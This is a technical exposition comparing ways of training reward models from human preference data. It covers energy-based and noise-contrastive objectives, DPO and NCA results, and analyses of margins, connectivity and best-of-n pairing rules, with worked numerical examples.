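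For text, Z has too many terms to add up. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020), Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues fitted a model of the same form as p_r, using a pretrained language model as q and human-written passages in place of the chosen responses. The task was to continue a text by 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,096, so Z had about 10^188 terms.

The gradient of the joint loss can be estimated from samples of p_r, without computing Z. The classic way to get these samples is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly makes random changes to a response so that the results eventually follow p_r. Gibbs sampling, one version of this, redraws a single token at a time. Deng and colleagues point out that each redraw requires running the network once for every token in the vocabulary. For a 40-token text, one full pass takes two million runs. Stopping early takes less compute,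 but *Energy-Based Modelling for Discrete and Mixed Data via Heat Equations* (2024) notes that short chains give inaccurate gradients and bias what the model learns.

Drawing from q is much easier. Since Z is the average of exp r under q, one can draw many responses from q and weight each by exp r. Deng and colleagues generated text this way, resampling from 10,000 continuations drawn from the language model. But draws from q rarely include the responses that made the joint objective attractive. In the example with E, 10,000 draws have a 1% chance of including it. When they don't, the estimate of Z is about 2.9 instead of 6.1 and the gradient on E is zero. When they do, the estimate jumps to about 330. A policy trained against r at β = 1 would be a better sampler because it would produce responses like E more often, but every stage of reward-model training would then need its own reinforcement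 learning run.

#### Noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation turns the problem into classification. Mix chosen responses with an equal number of draws from q, and train a classifier to say which is which. For a response y, the true log-odds in favour of "chosen" are log p_+(y) − log q(y), which is the ideal reward. One can therefore use r(y) as the classifier's log-odds and minimise

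−log σ(r(y_+)) − log σ(−r(y_−)),

where y_+ is a chosen response and y_− a draw from q. There is no Z in this loss. At the optimum Z equals 1 of its own accord, as long as q can produce everything that people choose and the network is flexible enough. Deng and colleagues did not rely on reaching that optimum, so they still estimated Z when they evaluated their model.

The method works for text, at least text that q might have written. On news articles, it lowered the language model's perplexity (roughly, the number of likely candidates for the next token) from 17.6 to 14.6. An ordinary language model with more parameters than the two networks combined reached 15.7. In a human evaluation, for 56% of the passages, more raters preferred the new model's continuation than preferred the original's.

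There is less evidence outside that range. Deng and colleagues warn that chosen and sampled texts play symmetric roles in the loss, so a classifier can succeed by learning the flaws of q rather than the qualities of good text. If q is poor, the task is trivial and the classifier learns little beyond those flaws. They also cite a study by Bakhtin and others in which a classifier trained to separate human from machine text was not robust to random perturbations. A reward model with that weakness would be easy to exploit, even though its training target is the density ratio.

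Another variant, called InfoNCE, trains the classifier to find which of n candidates came from p_+. Under the joint model, the probability that a given candidate is the right one is the softmax, so the InfoNCE loss is again the conditional loss. It avoids Z by dropping the extra term.

#### Energy discrepancy

A more recent method corrupts the chosen responses. Write s(y) = r(y) + log q(y), so that p_r is proportional to exp s(y). Models in this form go by the name of energy-based models, with −s as the energy. Now take a chosen response y and damage it at random, for instance by replacing some of its words, to get z. If k(z|y) is the probability of that damage, the energy discrepancy is the average over y and z of

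log Σ_y' k(z|y') exp(s(y') − s(y)).

The sum covers only responses y' that could have turned into z. A constant added to s cancels, so Z disappears. If the damage destroys all trace of y, any response could have turned into z, and the loss becomes the ordinary negative log-likelihood. With less damage, the loss compares y with a narrower set of similar responses. *Energy Discrepancies* (2023), which introduced the loss, describes it as interpolating between likelihood and score matching, a method that uses only how the density changes between neighbouring points.

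*Training Discrete Energy-Based Models with Energy Discrepancy* (Schröder, Ou and colleagues, 2023) states that the minimiser is unique up to a constant and reproduces the distribution of the data, provided z always leaves some doubt about y. That condition seems too weak. If the damage only removes the last word, the loss compares only texts that share all their other words, so each group of such texts keeps its own arbitrary constant, as happens with groups of responses that labellers never compare. The damage must therefore also link the groups.

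In practice, one draws M responses y_1, ..., y_M that could have produced z and computes

log(w + Σ_j exp(s(y_j) − s(y))) − log M,

where the constant w steadies the training. With w = 1, this is again a softmax loss up to a constant, with M damaged and repaired versions of y as negatives. The estimate is biased for finite M, though the bias vanishes as M and the dataset grow.

Schröder and colleagues tested the method on small physical models and black-and-white images, using M = 32 for the images, and left text to future work. The method had difficulty when the data filled only a small part of the possible space, but a base distribution q helped considerably in those cases. Sensible answers are a tiny part of all possible token strings, so a reward model would presumably need q too.

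### A preference model without the base distribution

One proposal for preference data does leave q out. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, define p(y|x) as the probability that people prefer y to every other possible response. Their Infinite Preference Model assumes that

p(y|x) = exp r_true(x, y) / Σ_y' exp r_true(x, y'),

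which is Luce's rule with all possible responses on the list. The final version, which Hong and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, makes the same central claim: this model always has a unique maximum-likelihood solution, and the Bradley-Terry model does not.

The solution they have in mind is a policy. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for r gives

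r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / q(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where q is the starting model and Z(x) is the partition function at β. Any policy π thus implies a reward, β log(π(y|x)/q(y|x)), and direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this log-ratio to preference data with the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy is optimal exactly when its log-ratio equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt.

Hong and colleagues prove that maximising the likelihood of the Infinite Preference Model always leads to this policy. The likelihood is greatest when the fitted distribution equals p, by the same KL argument as for the density ratio. Taking logarithms of both distributions shows that the fitted and true rewards differ by a constant. A policy's probabilities must add up to one, so the constant can have only one value.

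The theorem requires the infinite sum to converge. To ensure this, Hong and colleagues assume that only finitely many responses have any chance of being people's favourite. Rewards are finite for these responses and minus infinity for all others. Hong and colleagues regard the assumptions as mild, and the set of possible favourites may be very large.

As before, the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the score of a response y* that appears in no comparison. For example, a policy that minimises the DPO loss might give y* a probability of 1%. If that rises to 50% and all other probabilities are scaled down by a common factor, every log-ratio in the data falls by the same amount. The differences between log-ratios stay the same, so the new policy also minimises the loss.

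The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because its theorem assumes that p(y|x) is known for every response, while the counterexample for Bradley-Terry withholds one response from the data. The Bradley-Terry loss would also determine all the score differences if labellers compared enough pairs to link all the responses, Luce's rule held and the true rewards were finite. With a finite dataset, an unrestricted Infinite Preference Model would put all its probability on the responses that people happened to choose, and every other score would go to minus infinity. Both models therefore depend on the network's generalisation to score responses that the data don't cover.

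Leaving out q also changes what the scores mean. Suppose two answers are equally good, but q produces one in 20% of draws and the other in 0.2%. The first will be chosen 100 times as often because it is drawn 100 times as often. A joint model that includes q divides out this difference in frequency and scores the answers equally. If one treats the chosen responses as samples from p(y|x), the model without q scores the common answer 4.6 points higher. Optimising this reward with a policy that starts from q would then favour the common answer twice, through both the starting policy and the reward.

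Hong and colleagues treat chosen responses as approximate samples from p. They reason that a chosen response is better than the rejected one and countless meaningless strings, so only a limited number of responses could be better still. Their practical loss, which adapts energy discrepancy, also contrasts each chosen response with rejected responses and with answers to other prompts, so its effective target depends on where those negatives come from.

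### Relative and absolute scores

The two kinds of noise-contrastive estimation treat the constant c(x) differently. Picking the chosen response out of a set depends only on score differences, while judging each response alone also depends on the level of the score. Chen and colleagues compared the set version, which they call InfoNCA, with the single-response version, NCA, by training policies with the log-ratio β log(π/q) as the reward.

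Both can use numerical ratings as well as choices. InfoNCA turns the ratings of n responses into target probabilities by a softmax and trains the policy's log-ratios to match them. With two responses and a target of 1 for the better one, it is the same as DPO. NCA raises each response according to its target probability and lowers all n with equal weight. For a chosen response with log-ratio r_c and a rejected one with r_r, the NCA loss is

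−log σ(r_c) − ½ [log σ(−r_c) + log σ(−r_r)].

If one policy has log-ratios of 1 and −1 for the chosen and rejected responses and another has −4 and −6, the difference is 2 in both cases, so the DPO loss is 0.13 for both. The second policy makes the chosen response less likely than it was at the start, and its NCA loss is 4.03, compared with 1.13 for the first. The NCA loss on a pair is lowest when the chosen response's log-ratio, r_c, satisfies σ(r_c) = 2/3, or r_c = log 2. With one chosen response out of n, the minimum is at r_c = log n, so NCA stops raising the chosen response's likelihood when the density ratio reaches its ceiling. DPO can always lower its loss on a single pair by widening the gap between the two log-ratios.

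With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO and NCA reach the same optimal policy. In practice, Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of the preferred responses fell during DPO training and rose under NCA. They had expected this, because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the responses' rewards and can improve even as the preferred response becomes less likely. They suspect that this decline does the most harm in mathematics and coding, where the preferred response is often the correct solution.

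Chen and colleagues' results on reasoning tasks fit that explanation. They trained two models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model improved from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. Nearly all of NCA's advantage over DPO came from three sets of maths problems, and DPO did better on one of the two coding tests. The larger model fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and rose to 57.9 with NCA. When they varied the training settings, they also found that DPO could fail badly if the policy moved far from its starting point, while NCA did not.

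The results were different for general instructions. Chen and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, all rated by GPT-4. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, DPO on pairs scored 7.34, NCA 7.52 and InfoNCA 7.63. Both new methods learned from the ratings of all four responses, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of absolute scores. When people judged the answers, NCA beat DPO on pairs in 59.4% of comparisons, and InfoNCA beat it in 56.9%. A version of DPO that paired the best response with each of the other three beat it in 58.1%, so the new losses explain little of the improvement.

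Hong and colleagues later reran these methods as baselines for their own. When all of them were trained on the same pairs, NCA scored 7.39 on MT-Bench, below DPO's 7.55. With four responses per prompt, NCA scored 7.28 and InfoNCA 7.50. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA mainly for reasoning, where good answers are scarce and staying close to them helps, and think DPO may be better for tasks such as summarisation.

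## When do the two objectives give the same reward?

Real preference data differ from the joint model described above, because all the candidates come from q, including the one that people choose. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Pukdee and colleagues presented a paper on pairwise comparisons that describes what each objective learns from preference data. They begin with the distribution of triplets of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and assume nothing about how people choose.

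Let P(x, y, y') be the probability of a triplet in which people chose y over y'. The conditional preference distribution is the share of the comparisons between two responses that each of them wins:

ω(y ≻ y' | x) = P(x, y, y') / (P(x, y, y') + P(x, y', y)).

The paper's generative objective fits a model of whole triplets by maximum likelihood and then computes ω from the model's probabilities. The discriminative objective is the Bradley-Terry loss, which fits ω directly as σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')).

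### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which q produces with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. People choose by Luce's rule with strengths 1, 2 and 4, so they prefer B to A two times in three and C to A four times in five. The two candidates are independent draws from q. If they happen to be identical, a coin toss decides which copy counts as chosen. The triplets then have these probabilities:

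| | A rejected | B rejected | C rejected | Total chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen | 0.360 | 0.120 | 0.024 | 0.504 |
| B chosen | 0.240 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| C chosen | 0.096 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.146 |
| Total rejected | 0.696 | 0.250 | 0.054 | 1 |

A is the worst response but the most frequent winner, because q produces it so often. The conditional preference distribution corrects for this, with B beating A in 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12) = 2/3 of their comparisons.

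With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the logarithms of the strengths, which are 0, 0.69 and 1.39. The joint model with a known q instead recovers log(chosen/q), which is 0, 0.33 and 0.55 relative to A. A third option is a generative model that treats the chosen and rejected responses as independent and fits a distribution to each. Its best fit is the row and column totals of the table, and its scores, log(chosen/rejected), are 0, 0.66 and 1.32. All three rewards rank C above B and B above A, but the gaps between the responses differ.

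Changing q while people's preferences stay the same gives the following scores for A, B and C:

| q for A, B, C | Conditional | log(chosen/q) | log(chosen/rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 0.69, 1.39 | 0, 0.33, 0.55 | 0, 0.66, 1.32 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0.69, 1.39 | 0, 0.37, 0.64 | 0, 0.64, 1.29 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0, 0.69, 1.39 | 0, 0.43, 0.76 | 0, 0.66, 1.32 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0, 0.69, 1.39 | 0, 0.29, 0.47 | 0, 0.69, 1.38 |

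Only the conditional scores stay the same. The order of the responses is always preserved, because the ratio of chosen frequency to q is twice the probability that a response beats a random draw from q, and this probability is always higher for a stronger response. But for pairs the ratio cannot exceed 2, which compresses the scores.

The joint model's narrower range of scores matters once a policy optimises the reward. With the first q and β = 0.1, the optimal policy favours C over A by about 175,000 to 1 under the conditional scores, but by 42 to 1 under the joint model's scores, log(chosen/q). Raising β for the conditional reward would not reproduce the second policy exactly, because β scales all scores by the same factor, while the joint model shrinks B's score to 47% of its conditional value and C's to 40%.

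The generative scores also depend on whether developers keep pairs of identical responses. If they discard these pairs, log(chosen/q) becomes 0, 1.28 and 1.73, and log(chosen/rejected) becomes 0, 1.33 and 1.98. The conditional scores don't change, because comparing a response with itself gives no information about r. The effect on the generative scores would be small for long texts, which seldom repeat word for word, but it can be large for short answers.

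### Independent draws and the Bradley-Terry form

Pukdee and colleagues prove that ω has the Bradley-Terry form whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. If P(x, y, y') = P(x) p_+(y|x) p_−(y'|x), the odds of y over y' are

P(x, y, y') / P(x, y', y) = [p_+(y|x) / p_−(y|x)] / [p_+(y'|x) / p_−(y'|x)].

Each bracket involves only one response, so its logarithm can serve as that response's score:

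r(x, y) = log(p_+(y|x) / p_−(y|x)).

The argument does not use Luce's rule. A developer can make the two responses independent by having one system write good answers and another write bad ones. Pukdee and colleagues say that independence fails badly, and the Bradley-Terry model may not suit the data, when one response is made by editing the other.

A weaker converse also holds. If ω has the Bradley-Terry form, then some independent distribution Q produces the same preferences, but Q need not be the distribution that the data came from. One can construct Q by drawing the rejected response from any distribution μ that covers all the responses, and the chosen one with probability proportional to μ(y|x) exp r(x, y). In the example, people follow Luce's rule, so ω has the Bradley-Terry form, but the chosen and rejected responses are slightly dependent. The table gives "A chosen, B rejected" a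 probability of 0.120, while independence would give 0.504 × 0.25 = 0.126. This dependence is why log(chosen/rejected) is 1.32 for C instead of 1.39.

The form holds here because people's choices are noisy. Pukdee and colleagues show in their best-of-n paper that it breaks when the labeller never errs and both responses come from one candidate set, because the better response then always wins and no finite difference in scores is large enough to make a win certain.

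Suppose instead that the two responses are drawn independently, the rejected one from q and the chosen one from the distribution proportional to q times strength. With the first q, the chosen frequencies are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. Dividing by q gives ratios of 0.625, 1.25 and 2.5, whose logarithms relative to A are 0, 0.69 and 1.39. The Bradley-Terry loss gives the same scores. For example, the odds of C over A are (0.25 × 0.6)/(0.375 × 0.1) = 4, whose logarithm is 1.39. For data of this kind, the conditional objective, the joint model with a known q and the independent generative model agree.

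### Projecting triplets and projecting preferences

When no model in the chosen family matches the data exactly, each objective settles for the nearest one, and they measure nearness differently. The generative loss is

L_gen = entropy of P + KL(P ‖ P_model),

where both distributions cover whole triplets. For the Bradley-Terry loss, Pukdee and colleagues derive

L_BT = C + M · average of KL(ω(y ≻ y' | x) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))).

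Here C does not depend on r, and M is the share of triplets with two different responses (0.54 in the example). Each KL divergence compares two probabilities that y wins, and the average weights each pair in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

The base distribution enters L_BT only through those proportions. If some r makes every divergence zero, the proportions have no effect on the optimum, which is why the conditional scores above did not change. If no r fits all the pairs, the proportions determine how the optimum trades off errors between pairs. Changing q can then change the conditional scores too, and even their order, as it did when no set of scores fit the preferences among X, Y and Z.

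A generative model does not have to produce a different reward. Suppose it gives the two candidates probabilities from a distribution q_φ and then models the choice between them with a Bradley-Terry model:

log P_model = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')) + log q_φ(y|x) + log q_φ(y'|x) + log 2.

If q_φ and r share no weights, only the first term, the conditional log-likelihood, affects r, so the two objectives give the same reward on every dataset, however small. A joint objective changes the reward only when r also helps to determine which responses occur, as it does in p_r. That link caused the downward push on the gibberish response E. It might make a jointly trained reward harder to exploit, but it also made the reward's scores depend on q in the example.

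### An experiment with preferences that no score can fit

Pukdee and colleagues tested their account of the Bradley-Terry loss on synthetic data. Sixteen random vectors served as both prompts and responses, and the true score of a pair was the similarity of the two vectors after a small neural network had transformed them. One set of triplets followed the Bradley-Terry model. For the other, the researchers added cycles among three responses a, b and c. They raised the probabilities that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and lowered the reverse probabilities to match.

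The cycles were balanced so that each response's gains against one rival were offset by losses against another, and the true scores therefore still fit best. In a simpler case, a, b and c are equally good overall, but a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 60% of the time. The best Bradley-Terry scores are then equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and is wrong by 10 percentage points, no matter how much data it has.

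The table shows the results of training with the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over five runs. "Score error" is the root-mean-square distance from the true scores, and "probability error" is the average absolute error in the predicted preference.

| Triplets | Score error, Bradley-Terry data | Score error, cyclic data | Probability error, Bradley-Terry data | Probability error, cyclic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
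| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.069 | 0.100 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The scores approach the same target in both cases. The predicted probabilities stay three to four percentage points worse on the cyclic data, even with a thousand times more data. This confirms the theory, but only for an error that the researchers designed not to change the scores. Most departures from the Bradley-Terry model would change the scores too.

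A flexible enough model of whole triplets could learn the cycles and so predict preferences better. But no single r(x, y) can represent cycles, so a policy would have no score to optimise. The paper does not test this, since all of its experiments train with the Bradley-Terry loss and it compares that loss with the generative objective only in theory.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues find that how well the conditional objective ranks responses with limited data depends on the margin of each pair, which is the difference between the two responses' true scores, and on the learned reward's error in estimating that difference. The learned reward can put the pair in the wrong order only if this error is at least as large as the margin.

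To turn this into a bound, pick any threshold k. A pair with a margin of at least k comes out in the right order unless the error reaches k, and the share of pairs where that happens is at most the mean squared error divided by k². So

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (mean squared error)/k².

If 90% of pairs have margins of at least 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.04, the bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.9 − 0.16 = 74%. Doubling all the margins without changing the error would raise this minimum to 0.9 − 0.04 = 86%.

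The error in turn depends on connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons determine scores on the test responses. For two score functions f and g that the reward model can represent, take the ratio of their mean squared disagreement about score differences on the compared pairs to the variance of f − g over the test responses. The connectivity λ is the smallest value of this ratio over all such f and g. It is close to zero when two functions could agree on nearly all the compared pairs and still rank the test responses differently.

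If the family contains the true reward, all its scores lie between −B and B, and the chosen and rejected responses are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the mean squared error is at most a constant times

(1/λ) · (1/c_B) · [complexity of the family + M_B √(log(2/δ)/m)].

Here m is the number of comparisons, M_B = log(1 + exp(2B)) is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and c_B = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)) is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible margin. Raising B from 1 to 5 reduces c_B from 0.105 to 0.000045, which alone makes the bound over two thousand times weaker. Large margins make pairs easier to order, but they make the size of the margin much harder to estimate, for the same reason that strong preferences made other predictions fragile.

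For a short list of responses that each have a free score, λ depends on the graph of comparisons and is zero if the graph is disconnected. In the example, with equal weight on A, B and C at test time, λ is 1.47 for the first q and 3 for the uniform q. For rewards that are linear in fixed features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how much the training pairs and the test responses vary in each direction. In the counterexample by Zhu and colleagues, where only one of the m comparisons depended on the first weight, λ is 4/m for a uniform test distribution. As m grows, λ falls faster than the rest of the bound improves, so the guarantee gets worse.

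In the synthetic experiments, spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order made learning more accurate, mostly when there were few triplets. Choosing p_− to raise connectivity helped when the scores were far apart but made little difference when the margins were small. Very easy and very hard negatives both lowered connectivity.

Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real preference data. They trained a linear layer on top of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets: HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety; UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions; and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP). They then tested it on UltraFeedback comparisons that another reward model had relabelled.

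| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The researchers conclude that good accuracy requires both large margins and high connectivity. Accuracy is higher on SHP than on the safety datasets, despite SHP's smaller margins, and higher still on UltraFeedback, despite its lower connectivity than SHP. But four datasets are limited evidence for separating the effects of margins and connectivity, and accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF is no worse than on HH-RLHF, with about a quarter of the connectivity.

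The connectivity of UltraFeedback's own training pairs is also strangely low. It is only 0.0009, less than SHP's, but would be 1 if the training and test comparisons had the same distribution. Connectivity is a worst case over thousands of directions in the language model's features, and 10,000 pairs probably barely cover some of them. The measure may therefore reflect sampling noise as much as the dataset's subject matter.

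### What a correct joint model gains, and a wrong one loses

A joint model can learn from how often a response appears among the winners, even if its rivals were uninformative. In the independent version of the A, B, C data, both objectives recover the true strengths, but the joint objective needs less data. If q is known, the joint model estimates C's score relative to A from how often each is chosen. For a large number of comparisons m, the variance of this estimate is (1/0.25 + 1/0.375)/m = 6.7/m, compared with 20.5/m for the conditional estimate. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard errors are 0.08 for the joint estimate and 0.14 for the conditional one. The conditional objective needs about three times as much data for the same precision.

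With ordinary labelling, both candidates come from q, so the joint model's assumption about the rejected response is wrong. Its estimate of C's score settles at 0.55, which is 0.83 below the logarithm of C's strength. The conditional estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 after 1,000 comparisons, and that error falls below 0.83 after only about 50. The joint estimate is worse only if the goal is to recover the strengths, since 0.55 is correct as a density ratio.

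Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, prove a general version of this trade-off for exponential families, a broad class of probability models. They compare fitting the same model to inputs and outputs together (joint fitting) with fitting it to outputs given inputs (conditional fitting). If the model is right, joint fitting has lower or equal error in large samples. In their toy example with two binary variables, its error is three quarters that of conditional fitting.

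If the model is wrong, conditional fitting still converges to the best predictor in the family, measured by log-loss, while joint fitting may converge to a worse one. The conditional fit's remaining error also shrinks like 1/m, compared with 1/√m in general for the joint fit. Liang and Jordan caution that large-sample theory exaggerates the harm from small mistakes in the model. They would expect joint fitting to remain more accurate at moderate sample sizes if the model is only slightly wrong.

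A wrong generative model can still be more accurate than a discriminative one when data are scarce, as Ng and Jordan (2001) showed in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. They compared two classifiers that draw the same kind of linear boundary. Naive Bayes is generative and models each feature separately within each class, treating the features as independent. Logistic regression, which is discriminative, has the lower error with unlimited data, but it may need a number of examples proportional to the number of features, d, to get close to that error. Naive Bayes can get close to its own, higher error with a number proportional to log d.

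The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each probability separately, by counting. The chance that any one estimate is badly off falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a modest increase in examples is enough to offset a large increase in the number of probabilities to estimate. The classifier's error converges as quickly only if the features, taken together, usually favor one class clearly, as they do when many roughly independent features are related to the class.

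Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes and logistic regression on 15 datasets. In most of them, naive Bayes was more accurate with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the number of examples grew. The exceptions were mainly small datasets, which may not have had enough examples for logistic regression to catch up.

The size of the advantage depends on the generative model. Ng and Jordan discuss an earlier analysis by Efron, who compared logistic regression with a model that must also estimate how every pair of features varies together. That requires at least as many examples as there are features, so the early advantage disappears. Xue and Titterington (2008) warn against extending conclusions from naive Bayes and logistic regression to generative and discriminative classifiers in general.

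Reward models differ greatly from both classifiers. A joint model that learned the distribution of answers from preference data alone would have a great deal to estimate, and its errors could easily outweigh any gain. But developers usually have the language model that produced the candidates, so they can compute q exactly. The joint model then only has to learn r, and the main risk is a wrong assumption about how the chosen and rejected responses arose.

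### Which objectives fix the level of the score

The conditional objective and the joint model both leave an arbitrary constant in the reward for each prompt. The two forms of noise-contrastive estimation differ in whether they leave one, and Ma and Collins (2018) worked out the consequences in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*.

Ma and Collins's ranking form is the InfoNCE loss, with one real response and K random draws. It leaves c(x) free and works for any values of Z(x). Their binary form, which classifies each response separately, determines the scores up to a single constant shared by all prompts. Without the offset they include, it would determine that constant too.

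In exchange, the binary form requires a stronger assumption, that the network can represent scores for which Z(x) is the same for every prompt. Ma and Collins give an example where it can't, with two prompts and two possible answers to each. The answers have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 on the first prompt, and 1/2 each on the second. The model has one parameter for the answer with probability 1/4 and a single parameter shared by the other three.

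The ranking form handles this case correctly, because strengths of 1 and 3 reproduce all the probabilities once each prompt has its own Z(x). The binary form is fitted to the probabilities themselves, so the shared parameter is the average of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 7/12. On the first prompt, the odds of the rarer answer are then 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 3, even with unlimited data. Giving each prompt its own adjustable constant would fix the problem but add one parameter per prompt.

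A large network may come close enough without them. Ma and Collins trained language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, with 1,600 random negatives per word. For their smallest network, the binary form reached a perplexity of 104.8, compared with 110.6 for the ranking form and 111.5 for exact maximum likelihood. When they added a penalty that kept Z(x) near 1, the other two methods improved to 105.4. So most of the binary form's advantage seems to have come from holding Z(x) steady, which the other methods can also do. For the largest network, the ranking form with the penalty performed best, at 75.0.

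The ranking and binary forms both approach the precision of exact maximum likelihood as K grows. Ma and Collins bound the remaining gap in mean squared error by a constant divided by √K for ranking and a constant divided by K for the binary form, each under its own assumptions. The example with independent A, B, C data is the ranking problem with K = 1. Drawing more responses from q for each chosen response would close the threefold gap in variance between the conditional and joint estimates.

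A generative model that fits p_+ and p_− as separate, normalised distributions also fixes the level of log(p_+/p_−). But this does not make scores on different prompts comparable as measures of quality. Under log(p_+/q), the average of exp r over draws from q is 1 for every prompt, so a score measures a response against q's usual answers to the same prompt. If q gives only excellent answers to one prompt and only useless answers to another, and people are indifferent among the answers to each, every answer to both prompts scores zero.

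## How does the number of candidates change the reward?

A larger candidate set can change the learned reward even if q, people's preferences and the loss all stay the same. In May 2026, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar worked out how in their paper on best-of-n data. They assume that the labeller always picks the best of the n candidates according to some true reward, with no ties. Developers then form one pair from each set and train on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The winner is always the chosen response, but there are several ways to pick the rejected one:

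| Pairing rule | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Best-vs-random | A random one of the other n − 1 candidates |
| Best-vs-worst | The worst of the same n candidates |
| Best-vs-independent | A fresh draw from q |
| Best-vs-worst-independent | The worst of n fresh draws from q |

Developers mostly use best-vs-random and best-vs-worst. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) turned UltraFeedback into pairs by pairing the highest-rated of each prompt's four responses with a random one of the other three. Their own method pairs the best of 64 responses with the worst. The independent rules are less common but easier to analyse, because the chosen and rejected responses don't depend on each other.

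### The targets of the independent rules

When the two responses are independent, the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the logarithm of the chosen distribution divided by the rejected one. For best-vs-independent, the target is therefore

r(y) = log(p_+(y)/q(y)), with p_+(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F⁻(y) is again the probability that a draw from q is worse than y, and F(y) = F⁻(y) + q(y). This is the density ratio that the joint model with a known q also recovers, so the conditional and joint objectives agree under this rule for every n.

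For best-vs-worst-independent, the target is log(p_+(y)/p_w(y)), where

p_w(y) = (1 − F⁻(y))ⁿ − (1 − F(y))ⁿ

is the probability that y is the worst of n draws. Both targets keep the responses in their true order. For p_+/q, one can see this by writing the ratio as the average of n·uⁿ⁻¹ for u between F⁻(y) and F(y), which is larger for better responses.

Any single text response is usually rare, so F⁻(y) and F(y) are nearly equal and the best-vs-independent score is close to log n + (n − 1) log F(y). For a given n, this score depends only on the response's percentile under q. A response slightly better than 90% of q's output gets the same score as one vastly better than the same 90%, because an error-free choice shows which response is better but not by how much.

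Take the earlier responses A, B and C, which q produces with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but suppose that the labeller now always prefers C to B and B to A. The best-vs-independent targets are:

| n | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Sets that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.51 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 4 | −1.53 | 0.56 | 1.24 | 13% |
| 8 | −3.58 | 0.32 | 1.74 | 1.7% |
| 16 | −7.66 | −0.48 | 2.10 | 0.03% |

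C's lead over A grows from 1.15 at n = 2 to 5.32 at n = 8. This affects the policy much as a smaller β would. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces C 19% of the time with the n = 2 reward and 57% with the n = 8 reward. A developer who collects larger sets without raising β is optimising harder, perhaps unintentionally.

Best-vs-worst-independent spreads the scores much further. At n = 8 they are −4.09, 6.45 and 17.86, which puts C almost 22 points above A.

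### When both responses come from the same set

Best-vs-random and best-vs-worst have no finite targets of this kind, since the better response in a pair always wins. The loss is the average of

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

As with unanimous preferences, this loss has no optimum unless something limits the scores. Both rules use this loss and differ only in how often each pair appears.

Suppose the scores in the example must stay between −3 and 3. Under best-vs-random, A always loses and C always wins, so A ends up at −3 and C at 3 whatever n is. B's score depends on the ratio of its wins against A to its losses to C. This ratio is 6 to 1 for n = 2, which gives B a score of 0.95, and 1.7 to 1 for n = 8, which gives it 0.29. The 6-point gap between A and C is far from the best-vs-independent target of 1.15 at n = 2 but close to the target of 5.32 at n = 8.

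The best-of-n paper proves a general version of this convergence. If the scores are bounded, the average squared difference between the margins learned under best-vs-random and under best-vs-independent is at most a constant divided by n − 1. The margins differ partly because a fresh draw can be better than the winner of the set, with probability at most 1/(n + 1), while another response from the same set cannot. For best-vs-worst and its independent version, the difference shrinks geometrically, like ρⁿ for some ρ below 1, because as n grows both rules almost always compare the best possible response with the worst possible one.

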